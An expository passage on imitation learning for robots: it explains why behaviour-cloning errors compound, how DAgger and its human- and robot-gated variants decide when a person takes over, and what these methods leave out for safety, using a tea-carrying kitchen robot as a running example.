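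The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one trial. To succeed at tidying, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, with no partial credit. If it handled each toy independently, a 40% success rate on the whole task would correspond to about 94% per toy. For towels, where success meant folding and putting away all four, 62% corresponds to about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore have been more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, although tidying has the lowest score. Similarly, a small safety risk on each movement adds up over a long chore.

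"Unfamiliar" also describes only the homes, since Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. It used a separate fine-tuned policy for each chore, so the trials are good evidence that a skill can transfer to a new home, but not that one policy could do all three chores.

Figure stopped a trial and scored it as a failure whenever a person had to intervene for safety. This rule is sensible for measuring success, but it counts a run stopped for safety the same as a run that left one toy under the sofa, so the better policy's 183 failures don't give a rate of dangerous behaviour. Its 237 successes were not necessarily safe either, because the scoring rules measured where the objects ended up, how neatly the robot had arranged them and how long it took. A robot that swung its arm past someone's head and then put every toy in the basket would have scored a success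 if nobody had intervened.

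## Learning from demonstrations and why errors accumulate

In the simulated tests above, policies that did well from the usual starting position often failed when the robot started somewhere else. This is largely because behaviour cloning fits a policy to the situations a demonstrator reached, and a robot working alone soon reaches others.

### From recordings to a policy

Suppose the kitchen robot issues ten commands a second and takes 20 seconds to carry the tea. Each of the owner's twenty lessons then has 200 steps, and each step pairs what the robot sensed, *x*, with the movement she commanded, *a*. In the basic method, which Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, training pools all the pairs, here 4,000, and ignores which lesson or moment each came from. It then adjusts the policy's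 weights to make her commands as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ log π(*a* | *x*)

over all the pairs. Here π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to movement *a* in situation *x*. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is this sum with its sign reversed. For a policy that outputs a single movement, a common loss is the squared distance between its movement and hers.

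The finished policy returns a movement for any *x*, including camera images unlike any of the 4,000. The loss cannot penalise a bad movement for such an image, because there is no recorded movement to compare it with. The loss also measures only how far the policy departs from what the owner did, not whether tea is spilled.

### How one error leads to the next

Suppose at step 40 the policy moves the mug a centimetre to the left of every path the owner demonstrated. The next camera image differs slightly from all the recorded ones, so the policy's next movement is more likely to be wrong, and that movement may take the mug further from the demonstrated paths. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

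Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the effect in two video games. In a racing game, they trained a policy on laps steered by a person. The policy kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were similar and included few examples of getting back on course. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because the demonstrations included no jumps from that position.

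They also restate a worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Let *T* now stand for the number of steps in a run, instead of the set of approved tasks, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

cost of policy ≤ cost of demonstrator + *T*²ε

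The chance of a mistake during the run is at most *T*ε. After a mistake, the policy may incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. With *T* = 200 and ε = 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.2, and the extra cost is at most 0.2 × 200 = 40, out of a possible 200. The extra cost reaches this bound only if mistakes happen at the start and the policy never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the extra cost is closer to 20. In both cases, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the extra cost.

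A second bound accounts for recovery. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over for the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers, the bound is 0.2 instead of 40.

The two results use the same symbol for different error rates, so comparing them directly makes the second look better than it is. A policy can reach an error rate of 0.1% on the owner's paths by fitting her recordings closely, but to reach 0.1% on its own paths, it must also act correctly after its own mistakes.

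The recovery constant *u* depends on the task. If the robot carries an empty cup slightly off line, the owner could bring it back within a few steps, so *u* is small. If it tips tea into someone's lap, nothing the owner does afterwards will undo the scald. If that harm counts as a cost of 1 on every remaining step, *u* is as large as 200 and the second bound is also 40, so it gives no better guarantee than the first against serious accidents of this kind.

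### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower the error rate in situations that the learner reaches. The first round usually consists of ordinary demonstrations. Each later round has four steps:

1. **Run the learner.** The current policy controls the robot for *T* steps. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at each step with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
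2. **Label the situations reached.** For each one, the expert supplies the action she would have taken. The label goes into the record, but the robot doesn't carry it out.
3. **Add the new pairs to the data.** All the earlier pairs stay in.
4. **Retrain on the whole set.** This gives the policy for the next round.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation, which may not be the newest.

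If the kitchen robot drifts to the left of the armchair in the second round, the owner labels that position with a movement to the right. The next policy is trained on this example of coming back from the left, which her twenty tidy lessons didn't include. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

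The formal guarantee is weaker than the figure of 0.2 suggests. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available policy across all the situations collected. The constant could easily exceed 0.2. The proof in its simplest form assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The losses of deep neural networks don't have that shape. The proof also assumes that the expert's labels are correct, but a person who labels in this way has to steer an arm that doesn't respond.

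### Letting an untrained policy act

DAgger needs the learner to make mistakes so that the expert can label the states that follow. In a racing game, the program puts the kart back in the middle of the track after a fall, but a real robot has no such reset. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its original plan.

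The danger is greatest early on, because the first policies have the least data and may make many more mistakes than later ones, as Ross and colleagues note. Labels also don't prevent accidents, because the owner records that she would have held the mug level only after the robot has tilted it.

Mixing in the expert's actions reduces the hazard but does not remove it. Even if she controls a random 99% of the steps, only about 13% of 200-step runs would be free of the learner's actions, and one bad action may be enough to spill the tea. A maker could run the early rounds in simulation, or with cold water in the mug and a dummy in the armchair. Safer variants of DAgger also change who is in control and when.

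### A case where long tasks cost nothing extra

The *T*²ε bound led many researchers to treat long tasks as inherently bad for cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this need not be so. For cloning with the logarithmic loss given earlier, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the policy falls short of the demonstrator's reward by at most

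8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations, *R* is the largest possible total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of policies training can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear in the bound.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If the policy and the demonstrator agree at every step, the two runs are the same and the loss is zero; otherwise, the loss is at most *R*. It is therefore enough to bound the probability of any disagreement in a run. Longer runs give more opportunities to disagree, but longer demonstrations also provide more evidence for ruling out wrong policies during training.

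This is consistent with the older bound because Ross and Bagnell held the error rate per step fixed as the task got longer, while Foster and colleagues held the number of demonstrations fixed.

Their result assumes that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. It also assumes that the policy uses the same weights at every step, since otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. Finally, the total reward must stay within *R*. If every step can earn or lose a point, *R* grows with the task, and so does the bound, though in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

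The bound is also useful only with a lot of data. With only a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and δ = 5%, it takes about 1,400 demonstrations to bring the bound on the shortfall down to 0.1. With the owner's twenty lessons the bound is 7, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, and in both the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the run. Both demonstrators were neural networks, and the learner had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so a matching policy existed by design. That isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person steering a robot arm. If no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator, the length of the task can affect the shortfall, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

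They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no interactive method can improve on this result in every case. DAgger can still help in some cases. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first move is very complicated and the correction that follows is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

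### Movements that never match exactly

All these bounds depend on the chance that the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions. This works for chess, where two players can make the same move, but a movement command for an arm is a list of real numbers, and a learned policy will almost never match the owner's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, yet the chance of a mismatch stays at 1. With ε = 1, the older bound allows an extra cost of 40,000 in a task that can cost at most 200.

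For a robot arm, then, the size of the error matters more than whether there is one. A simple model, of the kind that *SegDiff* (2026) analyses, multiplies the existing deviation by a factor *L* at every step and then adds a small new error. Suppose the new error is 0.1 millimetres:

| Factor *L* | What happens to an existing deviation | Deviation after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% a step | 1 mm |
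| 1 | Stays the same | 20 mm |
| 1.02 | Grows by 2% a step | About 26 cm |

The total deviation over a run grows with the square of the run's length when *L* = 1, as in the older bound, and exponentially when *L* > 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a machine isn't guaranteed to stay in the first row, even if disturbances die away both when it is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. They construct tasks in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations can end up with an error proportional to 1.05^*T* times the training error, up to a ceiling. Over 200 steps, 1.05^*T* is about 17,000.

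The proof uses two machines that respond differently to the same commands, each with its own demonstrator. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. Each demonstrator's steering is stable on its own machine but unstable on the other, so a learner that imitates well risks amplifying its errors. A learner that sent no commands would be stable but wouldn't do the task. Similarly, the kitchen robot learns little from twenty steady demonstrations about how its arm and the tea respond to a jolt that the owner never gave them.

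Foster and colleagues reach the optimistic result by assuming that the policy can learn to match the demonstrator's actions exactly, while Simchowitz and colleagues reach the pessimistic one by allowing only approximate matches. The pessimistic result also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the machine responds, and it holds only for the worst tasks. The simulated walker had continuous actions too, but it did no worse on longer tasks. A maker can find out which case a robot resembles by pushing the arm a centimetre off course at different points in the task and checking whether it comes back.

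### Acting in chunks

The theorem about stable machines covers policies that are smooth, respond only to the current observation, and add at most a fixed amount of randomness. Its construction needs all three restrictions, and two popular techniques each drop at least one. A diffusion policy produces a movement by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can vary with the situation. With action chunking, a policy predicts a series of movements and carries out several before taking a new observation. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion reduced the accumulated error and chunking reduced it further. However, they prove that no method can avoid exponential error growth from demonstrations alone if the machine itself is unstable.

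Chunking makes a large practical difference. On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured an average success rate of 69% for single-step policies and 89% for chunked ones. On a separate set of ten tasks, the rates were 20% and 89%.

Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanation for why chunking helps, which is that a chunked policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Their test policies made no fewer decisions, choosing a new movement at every step, but based each one on an observation several steps old. These policies succeeded 94% of the time on the 90 tasks. Their explanation is that an older observation predates the latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. They add that the worst case also depends on what a command means. If it specifies a position to go to, errors can grow with the square of the run's length, while in their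 more general model errors can grow exponentially.

Acting on old observations is risky around people. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) used chunks of 25 movements at 50 a second, so the robot acted for half a second without a new observation. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor that stops the kitchen robot when someone approaches must therefore work independently of the policy.

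Park and Levine's simulations also show that more data may not be enough. They wrote programs that imitate features of human demonstrations, such as smooth and very similar movements, and could generate practically unlimited demonstrations this way. Single-step policies still failed almost completely on the two tasks tested. In another experiment, a policy got slightly worse when it was trained on five times as many demonstrations from the same source.

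They then trained policies on identical information, changing only the scale of some of the inputs. The training and validation losses were almost indistinguishable, but the success rates differed widely. Error in the situations that the policies themselves reached predicted success better, as the theory of Ross and colleagues would suggest. The demonstrations were scripted and in simulation, so the size of the effect on a real robot is unknown. Still, a maker who approves a retrained policy because its validation loss is low may be measuring error in the wrong situations.

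### Mistakes in the lessons

Each of the guarantees above compares the policy with its demonstrator, and Foster and colleagues state that the demonstrator need not be good at the task. If the owner carries the tea over a toddler's head, a policy that copies the owner perfectly will do the same, with zero imitation error. Keeping only successful recordings doesn't solve this, because an unsafe run can still succeed.

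Inconsistent lessons cause a different problem. Suppose the owner passes a floor lamp on the left in ten lessons and on the right in the other ten. A policy trained to minimize squared distance from the owner's actions learns the average and steers into the lamp. A diffusion policy can in principle represent both routes, though Lazzati and colleagues found little of this variety in the policies they trained.

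Even sensible behaviour can be hard to copy. In one LIBERO task, the demonstrator reached for a drawer handle, paused for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The scene barely changed during the pause, so a single-step policy could not determine when to end it. The policy learned to either wait or move, each with some probability, and in its own runs it strayed from the data at that point.

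The same thing could happen when the kitchen robot hands over the tea. Suppose the owner always waits for nine steps while the recipient takes hold of the mug, and lets go on the tenth. If all ten images look alike, a single-step policy learns to release the mug with 10% probability at each step. It would let go within the first five steps in 41% of handovers, perhaps before the recipient has a firm grip. A chunked policy can copy the wait, but it will still let go on the tenth step if the recipient is slow.

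The lessons may also leave out some situations. The owner spilled nothing in twenty attempts, so the robot has no example of steadying a mug that has begun to tilt. If the recipient always held out a hand, it has no example of waiting for someone who doesn't. A careful demonstrator can make this worse, because her recordings cover a narrower range of situations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the demonstrator keeps the machine stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for deliberately collecting more varied data. The owner could begin some lessons with the arm off course or the mug at a slight angle, preferably with cold water in it. Recordings of a person taking over from the robot can fill some of the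 same gaps.

In *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) argue that non-experts often don't know how a robot will interpret their demonstrations, and that ambiguous or poor demonstrations can then produce the wrong policy. Researchers usually respond by filtering out misleading examples or improving the learning method, but Mehak and colleagues propose training the people giving the demonstrations instead.

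The paper proposes an experiment in which participants would guide an industrial arm by hand through two tasks: placing an object at a target, and putting one on a slide at an angle that lets it slide down. One group would receive extra instruction in how the robot learns. The researchers would compare the speed and accuracy of the demonstrations and the robot's later performance, and use questionnaires, motion tracking and pupil size to estimate how hard the participants were working. The paper contains no results, and its planned measurements don't include a count of unsafe movements, which the maker of the kitchen robot would need to add.

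## Deciding when a human takes over

DAgger collects labels in situations that the policy reaches by itself, but labels don't keep the robot safe. An intervention can, because the person who takes control steers the robot back to safety and also records a demonstration of how to recover. With human gating, a person watches the robot and takes over when she thinks it necessary. This fails if she notices a problem too late. With robot gating, a program calculates a score at every step and calls for a person when the score rises above a threshold. This fails if the score stays low while the robot does something dangerous.

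### When the person decides

The best-known human-gated method is HG-DAgger. In ordinary DAgger, the expert steers while a program carries out only some of her commands, or none. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that the machine then seems slow to respond, so she may change how she steers or overcorrect, and her labels get worse. Their method gives her uninterrupted control:

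1. The policy controls the machine until she judges that it has entered an unsafe situation.
2. She takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy.
3. The program adds only her actions during takeovers to the training data, and retrains the policy at the end of the round.

The policy consists of several neural networks, and its "doubt" measures how far their outputs differ. The program records the doubt each time a human takes over, but does not use it to trigger the handover. The average doubt over the most recent 25% of takeovers becomes a threshold, and situations with less doubt count as permitted. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left its use as a trigger to future work.

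In tests of the method on a two-lane road, the car had to weave between stationary cars. In simulation, the policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from permitted situations and 7.5 when it started from other situations. Doubt therefore helped to identify riskier situations, but the policy still collided about once every 1.6 kilometres after a permitted start.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and a cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited to support many conclusions. If the HG-DAgger policy drove equally far, having no collisions is still compatible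 with a true rate of three per kilometre.

### Half a metre before braking starts

HG-DAgger relies on the person for safety during training, and Kelly and colleagues note that it is unsuitable where she can't quickly recognise and react to danger. Suppose an operator supervises the kitchen robot over the internet while its arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, twice the approved speed. She takes 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and press a button, and the connection adds 0.2 seconds. Before the arm starts to brake, it moves

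0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5 metres

If the arm then slows evenly to a stop over 0.2 seconds, it travels another 5 centimetres. If it takes a full second to avoid spilling tea, it travels another 25, for a total of 75 centimetres. At the approved speed of 0.25 metres per second, the arm would still move 25 centimetres before braking.

If a remote operator has to stop the arm, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres before it begins to brake, which is more than the kitchen robot's one-metre limit. The robot's range sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds, so the operator is a poor substitute for it. She is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a gripper closing beside a cup.

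The 0.8 seconds is an assumption. Kelly and colleagues report how often their policies collided, but not how quickly their drivers took over. An operator who is busy when the robot asks for help may need much longer, because she must first work out what is happening. If she takes five seconds, an arm that keeps moving at 0.5 metres per second will travel 2.5 metres. A robot that asks for help therefore needs a safe way to wait. Stopping is usually enough if the arm is holding an empty cup, but not if it is holding a mug of coffee tilted over someone's lap.

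### Showing the operator what comes next

An operator can react earlier if she can see what the policy is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a headset to draw the arm's planned path in the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm herself. The headset keeps showing the policy's plan, and she releases the trigger when that plan looks acceptable.

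Each plan contains 30 movements at 20 a second, so she can see 1.5 seconds ahead. The policy makes a new plan every half-second, so a movement that stays in the plan appears between 1 and 1.5 seconds before the arm makes it. If reaction and delay take one second, she has at most half a second left for braking. She may get no warning, because each new plan replaces the rest of the old one, and a dangerous movement can appear just as the arm begins to make it. The preview also doesn't show where a toddler is about to walk.

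Jiang and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm with four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. After five runs with corrections, a diffusion policy succeeded in 70% of trials on average, against 44% with HG-DAgger. A vision-language-action model averaged 77% on three of the tasks, against 58% with HG-DAgger. These gains may not come only from the timing of takeovers, because the method also trains the policy on the plans that the operator rejected.

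When Jiang and colleagues used ordinary cloning for both kinds of takeover, the preview gave no consistent benefit. Success stayed at 56% for picking up a banana, fell from 48% to 40% for the towel, and rose from 24% to 28% for cooking a carrot and from 20% to 36% for the lemon. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so four percentage points is a single trial. With their own training method, the preview raised success on all four tasks, by 8 to 32 points. This is good evidence that previews can produce more useful training data, but the study measured only task success and unnecessary recovery movements, so it doesn't show how many accidents a preview prevents.

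### When the robot asks

Human gating occupies a person even when nothing goes wrong. An early attempt to avoid this was SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016). Its ideal rule lets the policy act only if

‖π(*x*) − π\*(*x*)‖ < τ

where π\*(*x*) is the expert's action and τ is the largest acceptable difference. The program can't know the expert's action without asking, so a second network predicts whether the difference will be too large. If it predicts that it will, the expert takes over. The program then retrains both networks on what happened. In simulated driving, this let the researchers collect data from further along the road without crashing.

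A fixed τ does not account for how much precision the situation requires. Suppose the policy moves the mug at 20 centimetres per second where the owner would choose 12. The difference hardly matters in the middle of an empty room, but it matters a great deal just in front of someone's hand. A τ strict enough for the handover would cause needless calls during the rest of the journey.

SafeDAgger can also switch back and forth when the predicted difference hovers around τ. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to prevent this. For example, the expert might take over when the difference exceeds 5 centimetres per second and return control only when it falls below 2. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions so that the recordings cover more situations. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on three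 simulated tasks. It reports the same reduction, and a 60% higher success rate, when a real two-armed YuMi robot handled fabric.

EnsembleDAgger adds a second test to SafeDAgger's ideal rule. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several networks on the same task and let the policy act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the networks also agree with each other. Networks tend to agree in situations similar to their training data and to differ elsewhere. For example, suppose the owner would move at 10 centimetres per second, and five networks give these speeds:

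| Situation | Speeds from the five networks (cm/s) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cup | 10, 11, 10, 9, 10 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar mug | 4, 18, 9, 15, 2 | 9.6 | 37.8 |

Both averages are close to the owner's choice, so a test that measured only deviation would let the policy act in both cases. The variance shows that the second average is close only by luck.

Menda and colleagues saw this with a simulated pendulum. The deviation test let the policy act in scattered, often dangerous situations where it happened to match the expert, while the disagreement test kept it near recorded situations. On a simulated running robot, the disagreement test alone also produced better policies than the deviation test alone for the same loss of performance during training, and using both tests was the most cautious option. But the running task had no separate measure of safety, so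 Menda and colleagues used the distance covered instead.

### A budget for requests

EnsembleDAgger's thresholds are hard to choose in advance. ThriftyDAgger calculates them from the amount of help a person is willing to give. As Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe it, the program calls for help if either of two scores is too high:

- **Novelty** is the variance among several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger.
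- **Risk** is 1 minus an estimate of the policy's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less.

The supervisor sets an intervention budget, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the policy has already visited exceed it. Control returns to the policy when its action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for past situations. This risk limit is much stricter than the one that triggers a human takeover, so interventions last longer and control switches less often.

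Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which an arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Cloning succeeded in 24 of 100 trials. The counts of takeovers and human actions below are averages over successful training runs:

| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
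| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it used more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. LazyDAgger produced a better policy than SafeDAgger but did worse when a human could help, perhaps because it requested help less than half as often. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

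On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10 and behavior cloning in none. The two-trial difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger is weak evidence of which method is better. With human help, both succeeded in every trial.

Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as

*B* = *C*(*L* + *I*)

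where *C* is the number of takeovers in a run, *L* is the time lost in each switch, measured in steps, and *I* is the number of actions she performs in each takeover. In the ring task, this comes to about 3.9*L* + 20 for SafeDAgger and 0.9*L* + 44 for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden if each switch costs more than about eight steps. The formula leaves out time spent watching, which is the main cost of HG-DAgger.

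A budget limits the supervisor's work, but it makes the threshold depend on how much help is available instead of how dangerous the situation is. If 5% of situations are dangerous, two thresholds that each select 1% of situations will miss most of the dangerous ones. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot might then ask for help with a tilting mug during the day but carry on without help at night. For a hazardous task, the maker should set the threshold according to the acceptable risk and keep the robot switched off when there are too few operators.

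### Newer triggers

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) first calculates a region that should contain the expert's state at each moment of the task. Together, these regions form a tube. The method uses the robot's place in this tube, rather than the learner's networks, to decide when the expert should take over. In one tested setting, the expert takes over when the robot is more than 0.8 of the way from the tube's centre to its wall, and returns control when the robot comes back within 0.5. The policy can act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube.

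All the tests were simulations. On one running task, TubeDAgger needed 84 switches of control before the policy could do the task alone, compared with 536 for LazyDAgger and 109 for EnsembleDAgger, though its final score was lower than theirs. How much TubeDAgger reduces switching is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of counts. For a walking robot, one set gives TubeDAgger 187 switches and the other gives 10.

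The method also requires an estimate of how far through the task the robot is. If the kitchen robot waits three seconds for a child to pass, the program may compare the robot's position with the wrong part of the tube. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that too wide a tube can end the training too early.

Another approach is to predict when a person would step in. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a network to give a low score to the expert's actions and a high score to any action by the policy that differs too much from them. Training also spreads high scores to earlier situations, so the robot can request help before it makes the mistake. It requests help when the score is among the highest 5% for situations it has visited, and the expert stops intervening when the policy's action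 is close to the expert's again. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions get high scores.

In a driving simulator, the resulting policy succeeded in 82% of trials, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58% with the same amount of expert involvement. But the experts were neural networks, which intervened in the opening runs whenever the actions differed by more than a fixed amount. The method learned to predict that rule, and the tests don't show whether it could predict a person's judgement equally well.

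### Avoiding a sudden switch

The handover itself can cause an accident. If the policy is moving the arm left and the operator's controller is pointing right, the command reverses the moment she takes over. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) argues that this may not matter much when a robot handles stationary objects, but can be disastrous for one that has to keep its balance.

CubeDAgger blends the person's commands with those of several networks instead of switching control between the person and the networks. It gives the person's command more weight when the networks' uncertainty is high or when her command is far from theirs. It also adds slowly varying disturbances to the networks' actions so the robot encounters more situations.

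Kobayashi compared CubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on a real four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the policy kept control early in each run, so the operator exaggerated his movements to get it back. When control suddenly switched, he couldn't adjust in time, and the robot hit things such as walls. With CubeDAgger, all the training runs finished safely. After 30 minutes of training, the policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 trials.

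The comparison was small, with three rounds of training for CubeDAgger and one for EnsembleDAgger, which Kobayashi cut short because it put too much strain on the operator. Blending also makes the robot less likely to do exactly what the operator commands. If she commands a stop and the networks output 0.5 metres per second, an even blend would keep the robot moving at 0.25. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the blend.

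The methods differ in how far researchers have tested them outside simulation:

| Method | What brings in the person | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted deviation from the expert | Simulation; later a real YuMi robot |
| EnsembleDAgger | Deviation or disagreement | Simulation; later a real four-legged robot |
| HG-DAgger | The person's judgement | Simulation; a real car among simulated obstacles; later real arms |
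| LazyDAgger | Predicted deviation, with two thresholds | Simulation; a real YuMi robot |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk of failing the task | Simulation; a real surgical robot |
| TubeDAgger | Distance from the expert's usual states | Simulation only |
| Adaptive intervention mechanism | Predicted need for intervention | Simulation only, without human experts |
| CubeDAgger | The person contributes at every step | Simulation; a real four-legged robot |
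| Jiang and colleagues' preview | The person's judgement of the planned path | A real arm |

### Familiar but dangerous

Most of the robot-gated methods treat familiarity as a sign of safety. Menda and colleagues reason that experts usually keep away from danger, so a situation missing from their recordings is more likely to be close to it. This is plausible for a car that keeps to the middle of its lane, but some tasks have to be done close to danger. Menda and colleagues list "the conflation of safety and familiarity" as a problem for future work.

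Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a fork towards someone's mouth. The kitchen robot has the same problem when serving tea. Each of the owner's twenty lessons ends with the mug close to the recipient, so the most dangerous part of the task is also very familiar. The networks would probably agree, the robot would be inside the expert's tube, and its novelty score would be low.

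Networks can also agree because they have learned the same mistake. Five networks trained on the owner's lessons may all let go of the mug on the tenth step of the handover, as she always did, even if the recipient hasn't taken hold. Adding more networks wouldn't help, because the lessons contain no example of waiting longer. The networks also can't tell from a camera image how heavy a mug with a lid is.

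In one of Cai and colleagues' simulated drives, a car ahead suddenly turned and the expert intervened, but the disagreement among the networks didn't predict the danger. Later, the disagreement triggered a request on a bend that the policy was already handling well. The maker therefore needs to know how many dangerous situations a score misses and how many false alarms it causes, as well as whether it is higher on average in dangerous situations.

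ThriftyDAgger's risk score deals with part of the problem, because it can be high in a familiar situation where the policy often fails. But it estimates the risk of not finishing the task, not the risk of hurting someone. A robot that carries tea over a toddler's head and always reaches the armchair would get a low score. The maker has to measure that danger directly, for example by recording how close the mug comes to people.

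Cai and colleagues look separately at safety-critical situations, which they define as those where the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply. This definition makes sense for a car, but it would miss some dangers of carrying tea, because when the mug is above someone's lap, the right action may be to keep the arm completely still.

### One operator, several robots

Robot gating is attractive partly because one person can then look after several robots. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten participants, each of whom supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants also played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they had no other task and watched all three robots continuously. The averages per session were:

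| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found | Steps each robot waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38 of 350 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37 of 350 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 26 of 350 |

Participants completed more robot tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger, even though they were also playing a game. They also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suspect that participants found it difficult to watch three robots at once with HG-DAgger and were frustrated by SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions.

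The study is useful evidence about workload but much weaker evidence about safety. The robots were simulated, so a missed problem could leave a task unfinished but couldn't injure anyone. A robot that needed help simply waited, on average for 7% of the session with ThriftyDAgger and 11% with SafeDAgger. The sessions were also too short to show how well people concentrate over a whole shift.

Fading attention will probably become a bigger problem as the policy improves. At 20 runs a day, a robot that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about once every 16 months. A person who watches only that robot will see it succeed nearly all the time, and will have had little recent practice when she needs to take over.

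Robot gating replaces this long wait with alarms, most of which may be false. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of dangerous events but raises a false alarm in 1% of safe steps. With 200 steps per run and 20 runs a day, it raises about 40 false alarms a day. If one run in 100 contains a dangerous event, the operator gets about 220 false alarms for every real one. She may start to dismiss alarms without looking carefully.

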